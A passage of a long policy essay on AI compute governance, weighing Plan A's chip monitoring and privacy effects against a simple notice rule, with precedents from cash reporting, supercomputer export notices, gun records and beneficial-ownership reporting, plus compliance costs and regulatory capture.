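Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would also find the chips that companies already own, move them to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. Most chips sit in sites too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of all existing chips this way.

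If that estimate is right, governments could find nearly all the hardware in a crisis without having collected notices beforehand, which weakens Marsh's case for starting a database early. This would also be an example of secondary use, because sales records that a supplier kept for ordinary business reasons would help two governments locate and move the chips.

The monitoring would spread beyond data centres as AI took over more of the economy. The plan's text, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, confines AI-run industry to special zones "subject to similar transparency and monitoring schemes as the datacenters". From 2030 the two countries would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Plan A therefore combines a registry, a licence and usage monitoring, and a person could reject all of it while accepting a notice rule.

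### Alexander's defence

Critics had called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied that its duties fall on chip factories and very large companies, which governments already regulate in other industries, and he compared those duties with the American rules on addictive medicines. He guessed that the plan would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about the middle to about the 95th percentile of regulated industries, and that people who don't run chip factories or data centres would hardly notice.

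He also argued that Americans already live with worse, since his bank has a record of who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. He listed five chip controls, including checks on customers' customers and testing by an outside laboratory, and said that the Trump administration had enacted all of them that January with almost no protest. The chip controls are a weaker example than he suggests, because the January rules apply to exports to China, not domestic purchases.

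His better example is about the content of conversations. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided against it. So at least one AI company already reads some conversations and considers reporting them. OpenAI could still refuse to share them, but a government with its own access to the data would not need the company's consent.

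Most of Alexander's defence is about what hardware exists and what the firms that handle it must do. On that subject he is largely right, and the word "panopticon" is silly. He says much less about what inspectors could see once inside the data centre.

### Who could read the conversations

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argues roughly that Plan A could let governments read most of what anybody does. By this account, the plan would put nearly all AI work in monitored data centres, with optical taps that make the traffic physically available to governments as readable text. The plan's own forecast is that people will soon use AI for almost everything, from running a business to planning an election campaign. Because the plan bans new open-weight models, nobody could avoid the monitoring by running an up-to-date model on a private machine.

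Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, which means that the company does not store what users write or what the model answers. 1a3orn thinks this privacy protection is weak because it covers only a small part of the world's computing and nothing enforces it. The plan has elaborate arrangements to stop China or the United States from leaving the deal, including the ability of each to destroy the other's compute, but nothing comparable to make either keep its citizens' conversations private. The privacy rules are "a completely detachable part of the plan", and 1a3orn expects governments to drop them.

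This reading assumes that the taps give governments readable text. A system like that of Cankaya and colleagues would instead give them fingerprints and occasional sealed tests, which is much better. But the objection would remain, because the operator would still have to store the text, and a government that controls the operator could demand it.

### How much would stay private

According to 1a3orn, the plan sets worldwide limits for three categories of computing. Consumers could use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents with zero retention, on fairly weak models. Another 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means the operator keeps a random fraction of the conversations. Up to 100 billion could run with no promise of deletion.

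If the world reached all three limits, the fully private share would be

10⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = one millionth,

and the partly private share one thousandth. That comparison may be too harsh, because 100 billion chips is a very distant prospect. The plan's cap for the United States in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. Measured against those alone, the fully private category would come to 0.002% and the partly private one to 2%. At least 98% of the computing would still carry no promise at all.

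Shares of computing are a poor guide to shares of conversation, however, since a team of AI agents designing a drug uses vastly more of it than somebody asking about a rash. A rough calculation is more informative. Suppose the chips run at a tenth of their rated speed and the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each fragment of text it reads or writes, which is about right for a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. Then 100,000 H100s can process

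(10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁷ fragments a second.

Divided among eight billion people, this comes to 540 fragments, or around 400 words, per person per day. The partly private category is a thousand times larger and would allow each person about 400,000 words a day, far more than anyone reads.

1a3orn is right that full privacy would be scarce, because four hundred words is one short exchange and a more capable model would need more computing for each word. But ordinary chat with a model of this size would easily count as partly private. The work left unprotected would mostly be commercial (engineering, legal drafting, software, and long tasks that agents carry out for someone), which would do little to reassure a lawyer or a newspaper editor.

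### Whether the alternatives are worse

Kokotajlo replied to 1a3orn by asking what the alternative was. The plan's supplements describe several, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises. In Plan B, the United States sabotages its rivals' AI projects. Plan C uses up America's lead over China to gain some time for safety, and Plan D is an unrestrained race. Kokotajlo argued that all of these would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. Only Plan S, a shutdown of AI development, could plausibly be less frightening for privacy.

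Even that exception is doubtful. *Plan A by AI 2040*, which largely endorses the plan, argues that slowing AI research tenfold under Plan S would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because nobody could draw a clear line between forbidden research and ordinary computing.

Kokotajlo also conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more zero-retention computing. If he is right, a supporter could drop the two features that most alarmed 1a3orn and keep the rest of the deal. Another participant objected that, without the ban, terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

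One answer to Kokotajlo was that comparing plans on paper misses the problem. Any plan that limits the power of the governments carrying it out has a nearly identical version without the limits, such as "Plan A without zero retention," and those governments would have every reason to prefer that version. Kokotajlo said that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments including real democracies is far less bad than one dictator. That is true, but it doesn't explain why China or the United States would keep a privacy rule when neither needs the other to keep it.

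A commenter raised a more awkward question for 1a3orn by asking what would change, since the American government could in theory already spy on anyone who uses a commercial chatbot. Another commenter answered that today the government needs a good reason to suspect wrongdoing before it can make a company hand over recorded conversations. Without one, it would have to lie to the company to get them, an obstacle that access through the hardware removes.

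1a3orn's own answer was about open-weight models, which a medium-sized company can run on servers it controls. Small firms can also compete to sell private access to them. Most people never use either option, but 1a3orn compared the benefit to that of strong encryption. When a fair number of people use encryption, using it doesn't make anyone look suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to. When pressed further, 1a3orn said the chance that such models would stay legal throughout a rapid advance in AI was "pretty low" in any case, but saw no reason to stop fighting for them.

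Kokotajlo's comparison is a fair defence of Plan A against someone who accepts its forecast, but it shows at most that other plans may involve more surveillance, not that Plan A avoids it. Anyone who doubts the forecast has no reason to accept the surveillance in any of these plans. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this point in a response that Mowshowitz quotes. Buterin would side with the plan's critics if AI is a normal technology and would be closer to its supporters if superintelligence is due in 2030, but he did not know which was true. The writer Ramez Naam, who thinks a sudden leap to superintelligence is improbable, called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" that violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments.

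*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If it collapsed, each government would still have taps in its own data centres, but no foreign partner would be checking how it used them.

### Enforcement and the home computer

Adam Thierer had made a similar charge against licensing three years earlier. In a 2023 TIME article, excerpted in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he pointed to the "Orwellian" surveillance a government would need to stop unapproved developers from training frontier systems. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a licensing rule is useless if violators are never caught, and catching them requires looking for them. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance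 Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he instead proposed continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies.

Notice rules also need enforcement, and the amount of searching this takes depends on the threshold. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, sets the threshold at only 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Those draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Satellites won't find them, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and searches of buildings. Thierer's word would fit serious enforcement of that rule much better than it fits a rule about giant data centres.

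Some supporters of hardware controls use Thierer's concern about surveillance to argue for controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* warns that without export controls, preventing malicious use of AI could require "an intrusive surveillance regime". On this view, a government should control a few sellers so that it does not have to watch millions of users. This is a reasonable argument for restricting who gets the chips, but a much weaker one for requiring notice of purchases.

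A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who had built a desktop computer from cheap old server parts in 2016, had the more practical worry that the government would one day make people register such machines. The commenter also feared locks that restrict what owners can run, and would accept regulation only of hardware too powerful for an ordinary 120-volt outlet. Such an outlet supplies at most about 1.8 kilowatts, enough for two H100s and little else.

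Alexander replied that Plan A regulates AI chips, not phones or laptops. The plan estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. But he acknowledged that if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might have to cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, he expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s.

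Readers disagreed about whether such a redesign is possible. Some pointed out that AI chips already differ greatly from graphics cards and that banning the specialised designs would make training much more expensive. Others replied that graphics and AI both rely on linear algebra, so a chip that allowed only one would need some way to recognise what its owner was doing. That would mean monitoring how people use their chips at home, which is much more intrusive than requiring a report on a $3 billion purchase. One commenter predicted that manufacturers would design chips to fall just below any legal limit, and that officials would respond by extending the limit to cover more chips.

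Falling prices make the worry more realistic for low thresholds than for high ones. Alexander says the price of computing falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, hardware equal to 16 H100s would drop from $500,000 to $5,000, the price of a very good home computer, in about 13 years. The equivalent of the 100,000 H100s in Biden's order would take 37 years to fall that far. A legislature could remove the worry almost entirely by raising the threshold as hardware improves, or by exempting anything that runs on a household electricity supply.

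### What is left against a simple notice

1a3orn's main objection does not apply to a rule that requires reporting only a large cluster's owner, location and speed, because the reports would contain no conversations. Naam's complaint about the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments was aimed at the restrictions in Plan A, and extending it to a reporting requirement would take a separate argument. Thierer's charge and the home owners' fear would apply to a notice rule if its threshold were very low or never updated.

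The point about detachable promises does apply to a notice rule, which would probably come with assurances that officials will keep the reports secret and use them only for stated purposes. Later officials could drop those assurances as easily as they could drop zero retention. The statute behind the BIS draft already allowed the president to lift confidentiality. A civil libertarian should therefore ask what would happen if every promise were broken. If the rule required only notice, competitors and hostile governments might learn the size of a cluster that Epoch AI had probably listed already, whereas a government that tapped the cables could read its citizens' legal questions, medical worries and political plans.

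## Whether notice leads to wider control

A company willing to file a short report on its hardware might still oppose the rule because of what could follow. Some supporters have encouraged that worry. Scott Alexander, defending Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, recommends early, reversible steps that "put us in a position to make decisive moves later". Anyone who fears those later moves has a reason to oppose the early steps.

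### How one rule can make another more likely

A notice rule creates a list of owners, an office to keep the list, and a threshold that determines who is on it. If officials later want to license large clusters, they can use the list to find the owners. The office's staff know the subject and may want more to do. Officials can also widen the rule by changing the threshold, which attracts much less attention than a new law. According to the expansion argument, a notice rule that is harmless in itself can still make licences or usage monitoring more likely by making them easier to introduce.

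In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) explains when such predictions are reasonable. He thinks somebody who doesn't mind gun registration might sensibly oppose it for fear of confiscation, because registration can make confiscation easier without changing anyone's opinion of it.

Mandatory notice could lead to licensing by making it cheaper to administer. Suppose that 30 of 100 legislators want to license large clusters whatever the expense, and 45 oppose licensing on principle. The other 25 would support it if it were cheap, but not if officials first had to find all the clusters. Licensing would lose by 70 votes to 30 without a list of clusters, but win by 55 to 45 if mandatory notice had already provided one.

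Enforcement can have a similar effect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), an instalment of the same article on Volokh's group blog, describes hypothetical voters who would prefer marijuana to be legal but, once it is illegal, would rather have harsh enforcement than watch people ignore the law. If smugglers ignored a notice rule, voters could likewise come to favour harsh enforcement. Some advocates also want a first step because it gets people used to the idea of further control. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban and thought the real purpose of banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public".

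A sound version of the expansion argument has to identify people like those 25 legislators and compare how likely licensing is with and without a notice rule. If notice raised the chance from 10% to 15%, an opponent could count only a twentieth of the harm of licensing against it. It is a fallacy to treat licensing as inevitable after notice, or to predict it merely because both rules concern chips. Notice might even make harsh rules less likely, if Winter and Bullock are right about well-informed governments.

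Whether a notice rule leads to wider control depends largely on the reason officials give for it. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another article on slippery slopes, points out that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification, so one step leads to the next mainly through arguments. A government that required notice because giant clusters are rare would find it hard to extend the rule to small ones. If it claimed instead that it may ask about any lawful purchase that could lead to harm, the same reasoning would cover fertiliser, laboratory equipment and home computers.

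The list itself would save officials very little work in finding the largest clusters, because they could locate most of that hardware from public data and sales records. This makes notice both less useful and less dangerous. Opponents have more reason to worry about the office that receives the notices and the threshold that triggers them.

### Fifty years of cash reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required the Treasury to collect financial reports that would be highly useful to investigators. In 1972 the Treasury began requiring a report on any cash transaction over $10,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the system two years later in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*. Matsakis compared the White House's plan for cloud companies to this reporting rule in 2023.

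The threshold for reporting cash transactions is still $10,000. Had it kept pace with inflation, it would have reached $72,880 by 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Banks and other firms filed 12.9 million reports in the 2002 fiscal year and 20.9 million in 2023. A threshold that rose with inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of reports in every year since 2014. The rule came to cover more transactions without anyone having to vote for the change. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, complains that the rule now catches far more transactions than it was meant to.

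Officials also widened the rule on purpose. They extended it to more kinds of business, including casinos, which now file about a tenth of the reports. People split their payments to stay under the limit, so from 1987 banks had to add up each customer's cash over the day. Splitting payments to avoid a report is now a federal crime. In 1992 Congress authorised a separate duty to report suspicious transactions, including cash deposits that fall just short of the limit. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which holds the reports, later expanded the cash form to ask for details such as the customer's gender, and the form now has 57 fields.

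The rules on splitting are a good example of Volokh's enforcement mechanism, because people could easily avoid the threshold and this created demand for more rules. A compute threshold would also be easy to avoid. BIS's 2024 draft already addressed one way of doing so by dropping the condition that a cluster be in a single building.

It is hard to say how much cash reports help investigators. GAO estimated from a survey that 96% of the law enforcement agencies with direct access had used the reports in the previous three years, and that 47% searched them as a standard part of every case. But agencies had used FinCEN's main search system to open only about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed over ten years. About 64% of agencies said they could have worked just as efficiently from suspicious activity reports. Criminal investigators at the tax service traced about 35 cases a year to cash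 reports, or roughly one for every half a million filed, though few other agencies keep count. Criminals who try to avoid the reports also often do something else that a bank notices, and these figures don't capture that effect.

Agencies search cash reports much more often as searching has become easier. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1991) found that federal agencies had consulted more than 15,000 reports in a year. In 2023, federal, state and local agencies opened about four million. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because some modern systems record an access whenever a page loads. But by 2023, nine federal agencies could also download the reports and combine them with their own records, which Solove calls aggregation.

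Analysts at the Cato Institute have long argued that these reports let the government search people's finances without a warrant, and that Congress should repeal the duty to file them. Milder critics would keep the reports but raise the threshold. GAO calculated in 1994 that a $20,000 threshold would halve the number of reports. Congress ordered the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had still not reported in July 2024. Opposition from investigators is one obstacle to raising it, since 76% of agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime.

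Pressure to raise the limit for cash reports grew in 2025 and 2026. *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) describes the Streamline Act, a bill that would raise the limit to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. FinCEN (2026) proposed an overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes but left the limit unchanged. In June, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) and a colleague wrote that they were "deeply disappointed". According to the law firm Orrick (2026), their letter said banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director said in July that Treasury officials might raise the limit after all.

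FinCEN has also pulled back in other areas. In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a six-year-old plan to lower a record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The same month, FinCEN proposed to write into its rules that banks need not identify a company's owners each time the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

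Cash reporting grew for half a century before it met much resistance. Through inflation and deliberate additions, it came to cover more people and require more information about them. It did not become a licensing requirement, and a person can still withdraw $50,000 without an official's permission. A libertarian has good reason to expect the same of a compute rule with a fixed threshold.

### The supercomputer notices of 1998 to 2001

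In the closest precedent for compute, the government required notice after it had loosened controls. In 1996 the Clinton administration let American firms sell fairly powerful computers to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a licence, and left the firms to judge whether a buyer was civilian. Several machines then reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute. In November 1997 Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before such sales.

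The Department of Commerce announced in 1998 that the duty to give notice covered computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Faster computers already needed a licence. The lower figure is 2 × 10⁹ operations a second, and a single H100 is about 500,000 times as fast.

This notice came with a waiting period. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) explains that an exporter filled in the ordinary licence application form but ticked the box marked "Other". If no department objected within ten days, the exporter could ship the computer on the eleventh. If one objected, the bureau gave the notice a licence application number and processed it as an application. Officials could therefore turn notice into licensing for individual sales without asking for a new form.

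Officials demanded licence applications fairly sparingly. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices in roughly the first thirteen months. Officials let 828 sales proceed and demanded applications for 101, or about 11%, mostly because they suspected a link to an army or a weapons programme. This is better evidence that notice is useful than anything from Biden's order, but its usefulness depended on the power to stop a sale.

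Computers soon outran the threshold:

| Date | Notice required above (MTOPS) | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 | 20,000 |
| 14 August 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| 26 February 2001 | 28,000 | 85,000 |
| 20 March 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The licence figures are for civilian buyers in the countries covered by the notice rule. In little more than a year, the government raised the notice threshold more than fortyfold. Another GAO report, from November 1999, noted that single processors from Motorola and AMD already exceeded the original threshold of 2,000. President Clinton's report to Congress that July acknowledged that the newly exempt computers had significant military uses but said they were too widely available to control.

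By March 2001 the two thresholds were equal, so every computer that required notice also required a licence, and the notices stopped. The statute remained, and McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, record that the House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. They put the speed of an ordinary new desktop in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the original threshold a firm would have had to notify the government before sending one to India.

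The rule shrank because manufacturers were losing sales to its outdated threshold, and because Congress had let the president raise that threshold after sending a report and waiting six months. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The cash threshold also became outdated, but much more slowly, and no one lost foreign customers because of it.

### Alexander's comparison with controlled drugs

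Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, accept inspections and have to keep the drugs secure. Pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Alexander admits the system is extremely annoying for doctors and patients, who deal with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but he doesn't think it has turned life into a panopticon.

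That reasonably describes life under the system, but it is a weak answer to the expansion argument. The drug rules are a licensing scheme, since the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can refuse or revoke a registration. The agency also limits how much of some drugs manufacturers may produce each year. Alexander himself mentions police raids without warning, street searches and Latin American cartels as indirect effects of banning cocaine. He treats the ban and the paperwork as separate cases, although the same agency enforces both under the same 1970 statute. He adds that chip factories would be even easier to regulate than drug factories, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them, but this is unlikely to reassure opponents of regulation.

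Earlier drug law is worse for his case. The Harrison Act of 1914 required people who sold or prescribed opiates and cocaine to register with the tax authorities, pay a small tax and keep records. It left doctors free to prescribe in the course of their professional practice. Treasury officials decided that this freedom did not cover supplying an addict merely to keep him comfortable, and in 1919 the Supreme Court agreed. Within five years, the government had turned a registration law into a ban on a treatment that many doctors considered legitimate. Officials who wanted to stop the drug use itself achieved this without a new statute, by interpreting the vague phrase "professional practice" narrowly.

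### The gun registry that Congress forbade

Gun owners feared that sales records would lead to wider control, and they persuaded Congress to limit the government's access to them. Since 1968 licensed dealers have had to record their sales, but the records normally stay with the dealer. In 1978 the federal firearms bureau, known as ATF, proposed that dealers send it quarterly sales reports, and Congress refused to fund the plan. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 then prohibited any new regulation that would transfer dealers' records to a government facility or establish a registry of guns, owners or sales. ATF therefore has to trace a gun found at a crime scene by asking the manufacturer where it went and following it from there to the dealer.

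The fear that notice leads to wider control had some basis. Britain has required certificates for pistols and rifles since 1920, so when Parliament banned nearly all handguns in 1997, the police already knew who owned them legally. The certificate was a licence rather than a notice, and the ban came 77 years later, but the records helped the police enforce it. Americans have had to register machine guns with the federal government since 1934. The 1986 act that forbade a general gun registry also closed the machine-gun registry to new civilian weapons, which in effect banned civilians from owning new machine guns.

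The prohibition has mostly held, and there is still no general federal registry of ordinary guns. But one narrow notice rule has grown somewhat. Federal law requires dealers to report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, and in 2011 ATF extended this to certain rifles in the four states that border Mexico. The government also has far more records than Congress probably imagined in 1986. Dealers who go out of business must send their records to ATF, which held about 920 million of them by late 2021, though ATF says it can't search them by the owner's name.

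### Company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act became law in January 2021 and required most small companies to tell FinCEN who really owned or controlled them. Leddy explains in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that supporters wanted to help investigators uncover the abuse of shell companies. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file.

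The duty to report beneficial owners began on 1 January 2024, and an interim rule removed it for American companies on 26 March 2025 (Weber and Issar, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*, 2026). In August 2026 the government made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury also promised to delete the information Americans had already supplied (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

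This duty shrank faster than any of the others because millions of people had to fill in the form themselves, some of them sued, and the new president had promised to cut red tape. The law firm Butler Snow warns in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) that domestic companies may not stay exempt. The exemption is a regulation, so a later administration could try to reverse it, though it would have to collect the information again.

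### Which precedent compute resembles

The cash-reporting threshold stayed low partly because investigators liked having the data and most bank customers never noticed the reports. A rule like BIS's 2024 draft would cover a few companies that are rich enough to lobby, and no police force depends on the data yet. At first the rule would probably be easier to scale back than cash reporting, but that would change once agencies came to rely on the reports in their daily work.

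The short history of compute reporting also fits poorly with the argument that notice leads to wider control. Biden's order never led to a permanent rule. The government issued the strictest controls, the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 licence requirement for rented compute, without first having a list of owners.

An opponent could answer that the survey and the drafts taught BIS how to regulate the industry. But a government that is worried enough about China seems willing to go straight to licensing, whether or not it has tried notice first. That makes licensing more likely even without a notice rule, so less of the danger can be attributed to notice. Licensing domestic purchases would be a much bigger step, and the precedents are weaker evidence about it.

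### Safeguards

The simplest protection is an indexed threshold, like the one in American merger law. Since 2005 the antitrust agencies have adjusted the minimum size of a reportable merger every year in line with national income, and by 2025 it had risen from $50 million to $126.4 million. The Streamline Act would similarly index the threshold for reporting cash transactions.

A compute threshold would need a faster index, tied to hardware. Consumer prices took 51 years to rise by a factor of 7.3 after the Treasury chose $10,000. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, as Alexander says, the cost of a cluster at a fixed threshold would fall by the same factor in

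ln 7.3 ÷ ln (1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 5.6 years.

The threshold could be set at a tenth of the largest known cluster. For Colossus 2, projected to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents, that would be 140,000. The first system to reach a dangerous level will probably come from one of the largest clusters, even if, as supporters might object, better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous too.

An expiry date forces a rule's supporters to defend it again, and sometimes the rule lapses. The federal ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Other controls have continued past their expiry dates. FinCEN has used temporary orders to lower the cash threshold for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses near the Mexican border, first to $200 in March 2025 and later to $1,000. The order that PolicyRisk summarises ran from 7 March to 2 September 2026, but it was a renewal. When the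 Export Administration Act expired in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls going until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. A compute law with an expiry date would therefore also have to prevent the agency or the president from renewing it alone.

Limits on use are the weakest of the safeguards. Agencies that search cash reports sign agreements about how they will use the data, but FinCEN does not track what they do with the data they download. Congress can also remove even strict legal limits in an emergency. It lifted the confidentiality of census records in 1942, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C.

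The gun law suggests a better approach, which is for the government not to hold the records at all. Chip sellers and cloud providers could store them and hand over particular entries for a particular investigation. This is close to Mill's poison register. It would be enough to trace a cluster after something had gone wrong, but it would not give officials the early warning that supporters want.

Deletion has better precedents. The FBI must destroy its records of approved gun purchases within 24 hours, and the ownership database shows that a government can delete much larger collections. But Aschettino, in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, describes that deletion as a single event, and it happened only because an administration disliked the law. A fixed deletion schedule would be safer and should hinder investigators little. Agencies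 had opened 5.7% of cash reports within three years of filing and 7.6% within nine, so about three-quarters of the use came in the first three years. Old compute notices should be even less useful, because a list of chips goes out of date faster than a bank record.

Mandatory notice seems most likely to grow from a short form into a long questionnaire, and requiring a court order for follow-up questions would address that. A compute law could let BIS collect a cluster's owner, location and speed, and require a judge's approval for anything more. Cash reporting offers no precedent for this limit, since 327 law enforcement agencies can search the reports directly without a judge's permission.

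The law would also have to state that a filing is not by itself a reason to investigate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* explains that the Fourth Amendment prevents the police from searching every home for guns, but a gun registration list could help them justify searching a particular one.

Safeguards like these can help supporters too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* treats constitutions partly as such safeguards, because people can accept a modest rule more easily if something prevents the extreme one. In 2008 the Supreme Court provided roughly this assurance for guns when it held that the Constitution protects a right to keep a handgun at home. It has never recognised a similar right to own chips, so Congress could later remove any protections it wrote into a compute law.

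An indexed threshold, automatic deletion and a closed list of questions would weaken the expansion argument but not refute it. With these safeguards, a notice rule could not spread quietly as cash reporting did, and anyone who wanted to widen it would have to win a public vote. A hostile Congress would pose the same danger to opponents of licensing if no notice rule existed. But a natural-rights libertarian would still object to the duty to report, and the safeguards would not remove the office that collects the reports. The bureau that ran the supercomputer notices continued after they ended in 2001, was renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002, and drafted the compute reporting rule in 2024.

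## Costs, incumbents and the concentration of power

The trade associations that commented on BIS's draft in October 2024 said little about rights. They accepted that companies might have to report, but complained about the workload, the handling of secrets and, in one case, the effect on start-ups. Libertarian analysts make some of the same complaints and add that entangling government with an industry is dangerous in itself. Unlike claims about natural rights, these objections depend on what a notice rule would do in practice, so evidence can count against them.

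### The price of a report

BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year, or 333 for each of 15 companies. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA said this "vastly underestimates" the burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which surveyed its members, said the estimate was too low because a company would have to involve the teams that run its hardware, build its models and test them for safety, the staff who forecast customers' demand for compute, and lawyers for all of these. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also thought the estimate much too low, but none of the three groups offered its own.

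The number matters less than one might expect. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so a cluster at the threshold costs $4 billion. At $200 for an hour of an engineer's or lawyer's time, BIS's estimate comes to about $67,000 a year. If the true burden were ten times as large, it would be $670,000, or 0.017% of the price of the chips. To reach even 1% of that price, the reports would have to take

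$40,000,000 ÷ $200 = 200,000 hours a year,

which is full-time work for about 100 people. For comparison, if Plan A raised chip prices by 3%, in line with Alexander's guess, the same purchase would cost $120 million more.

Answering the questions about models would also take most of the work. An owner who had to report only a cluster's location and speed would not need to consult the safety testers.

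The associations' requests were modest. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and for permission to confirm that a cluster was still running without describing it again. BIS could have granted all of this with little burden on itself. But MIRI (2024), which supported the rule, asked for additional reports between the quarterly ones, due within about a week, whenever a company unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold.

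### How a rule can protect the companies it regulates

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The process usually starts with a fixed cost. If compliance costs every company $1 million a year, a giant will not notice, but a start-up with a $5 million budget loses a fifth of it.

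Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. CCIA asked BIS to develop its questionnaire in close consultation with industry, especially the companies likely to exceed the threshold. CCIA and SIIA both recommended that BIS count compute by the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. SIIA also wanted the questions to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development. These requests may be innocent, since these companies know more than anyone else about measuring training runs, but a regulator who relies on them for definitions will tend to see the industry as they do.

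If the resulting rule suits the big companies and keeps out newcomers, those companies have a reason to defend it. In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, Crews (2026) expects this from the industrial policy that OpenAI proposed in April 2026. Crews argues that reporting obligations and other compliance costs would fall hardest on "smaller and more agile innovators", while subsidies and partnerships with government would favour a handful of dominant companies.

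A notice rule that applies only to the largest buyers can hardly protect incumbents from start-ups. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing, and one that reaches it has just spent billions of dollars. If anything, the rule puts a small burden on incumbents that their challengers escape. SIIA's worry about start-ups is stronger against the draft's other trigger, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which a company could reach on rented chips for about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate. If reporting cost ten times what BIS expected, it would add about 1% to that bill, which is a real cost but too small to keep out a serious competitor.

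The threshold could fall, however. MIRI told BIS that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, and that BIS might therefore need to lower its thresholds. MIRI did not propose an automatic schedule, but the table below shows what would happen if the hardware threshold halved every eight months and the price of computing fell by 30% a year, which is Alexander's figure.

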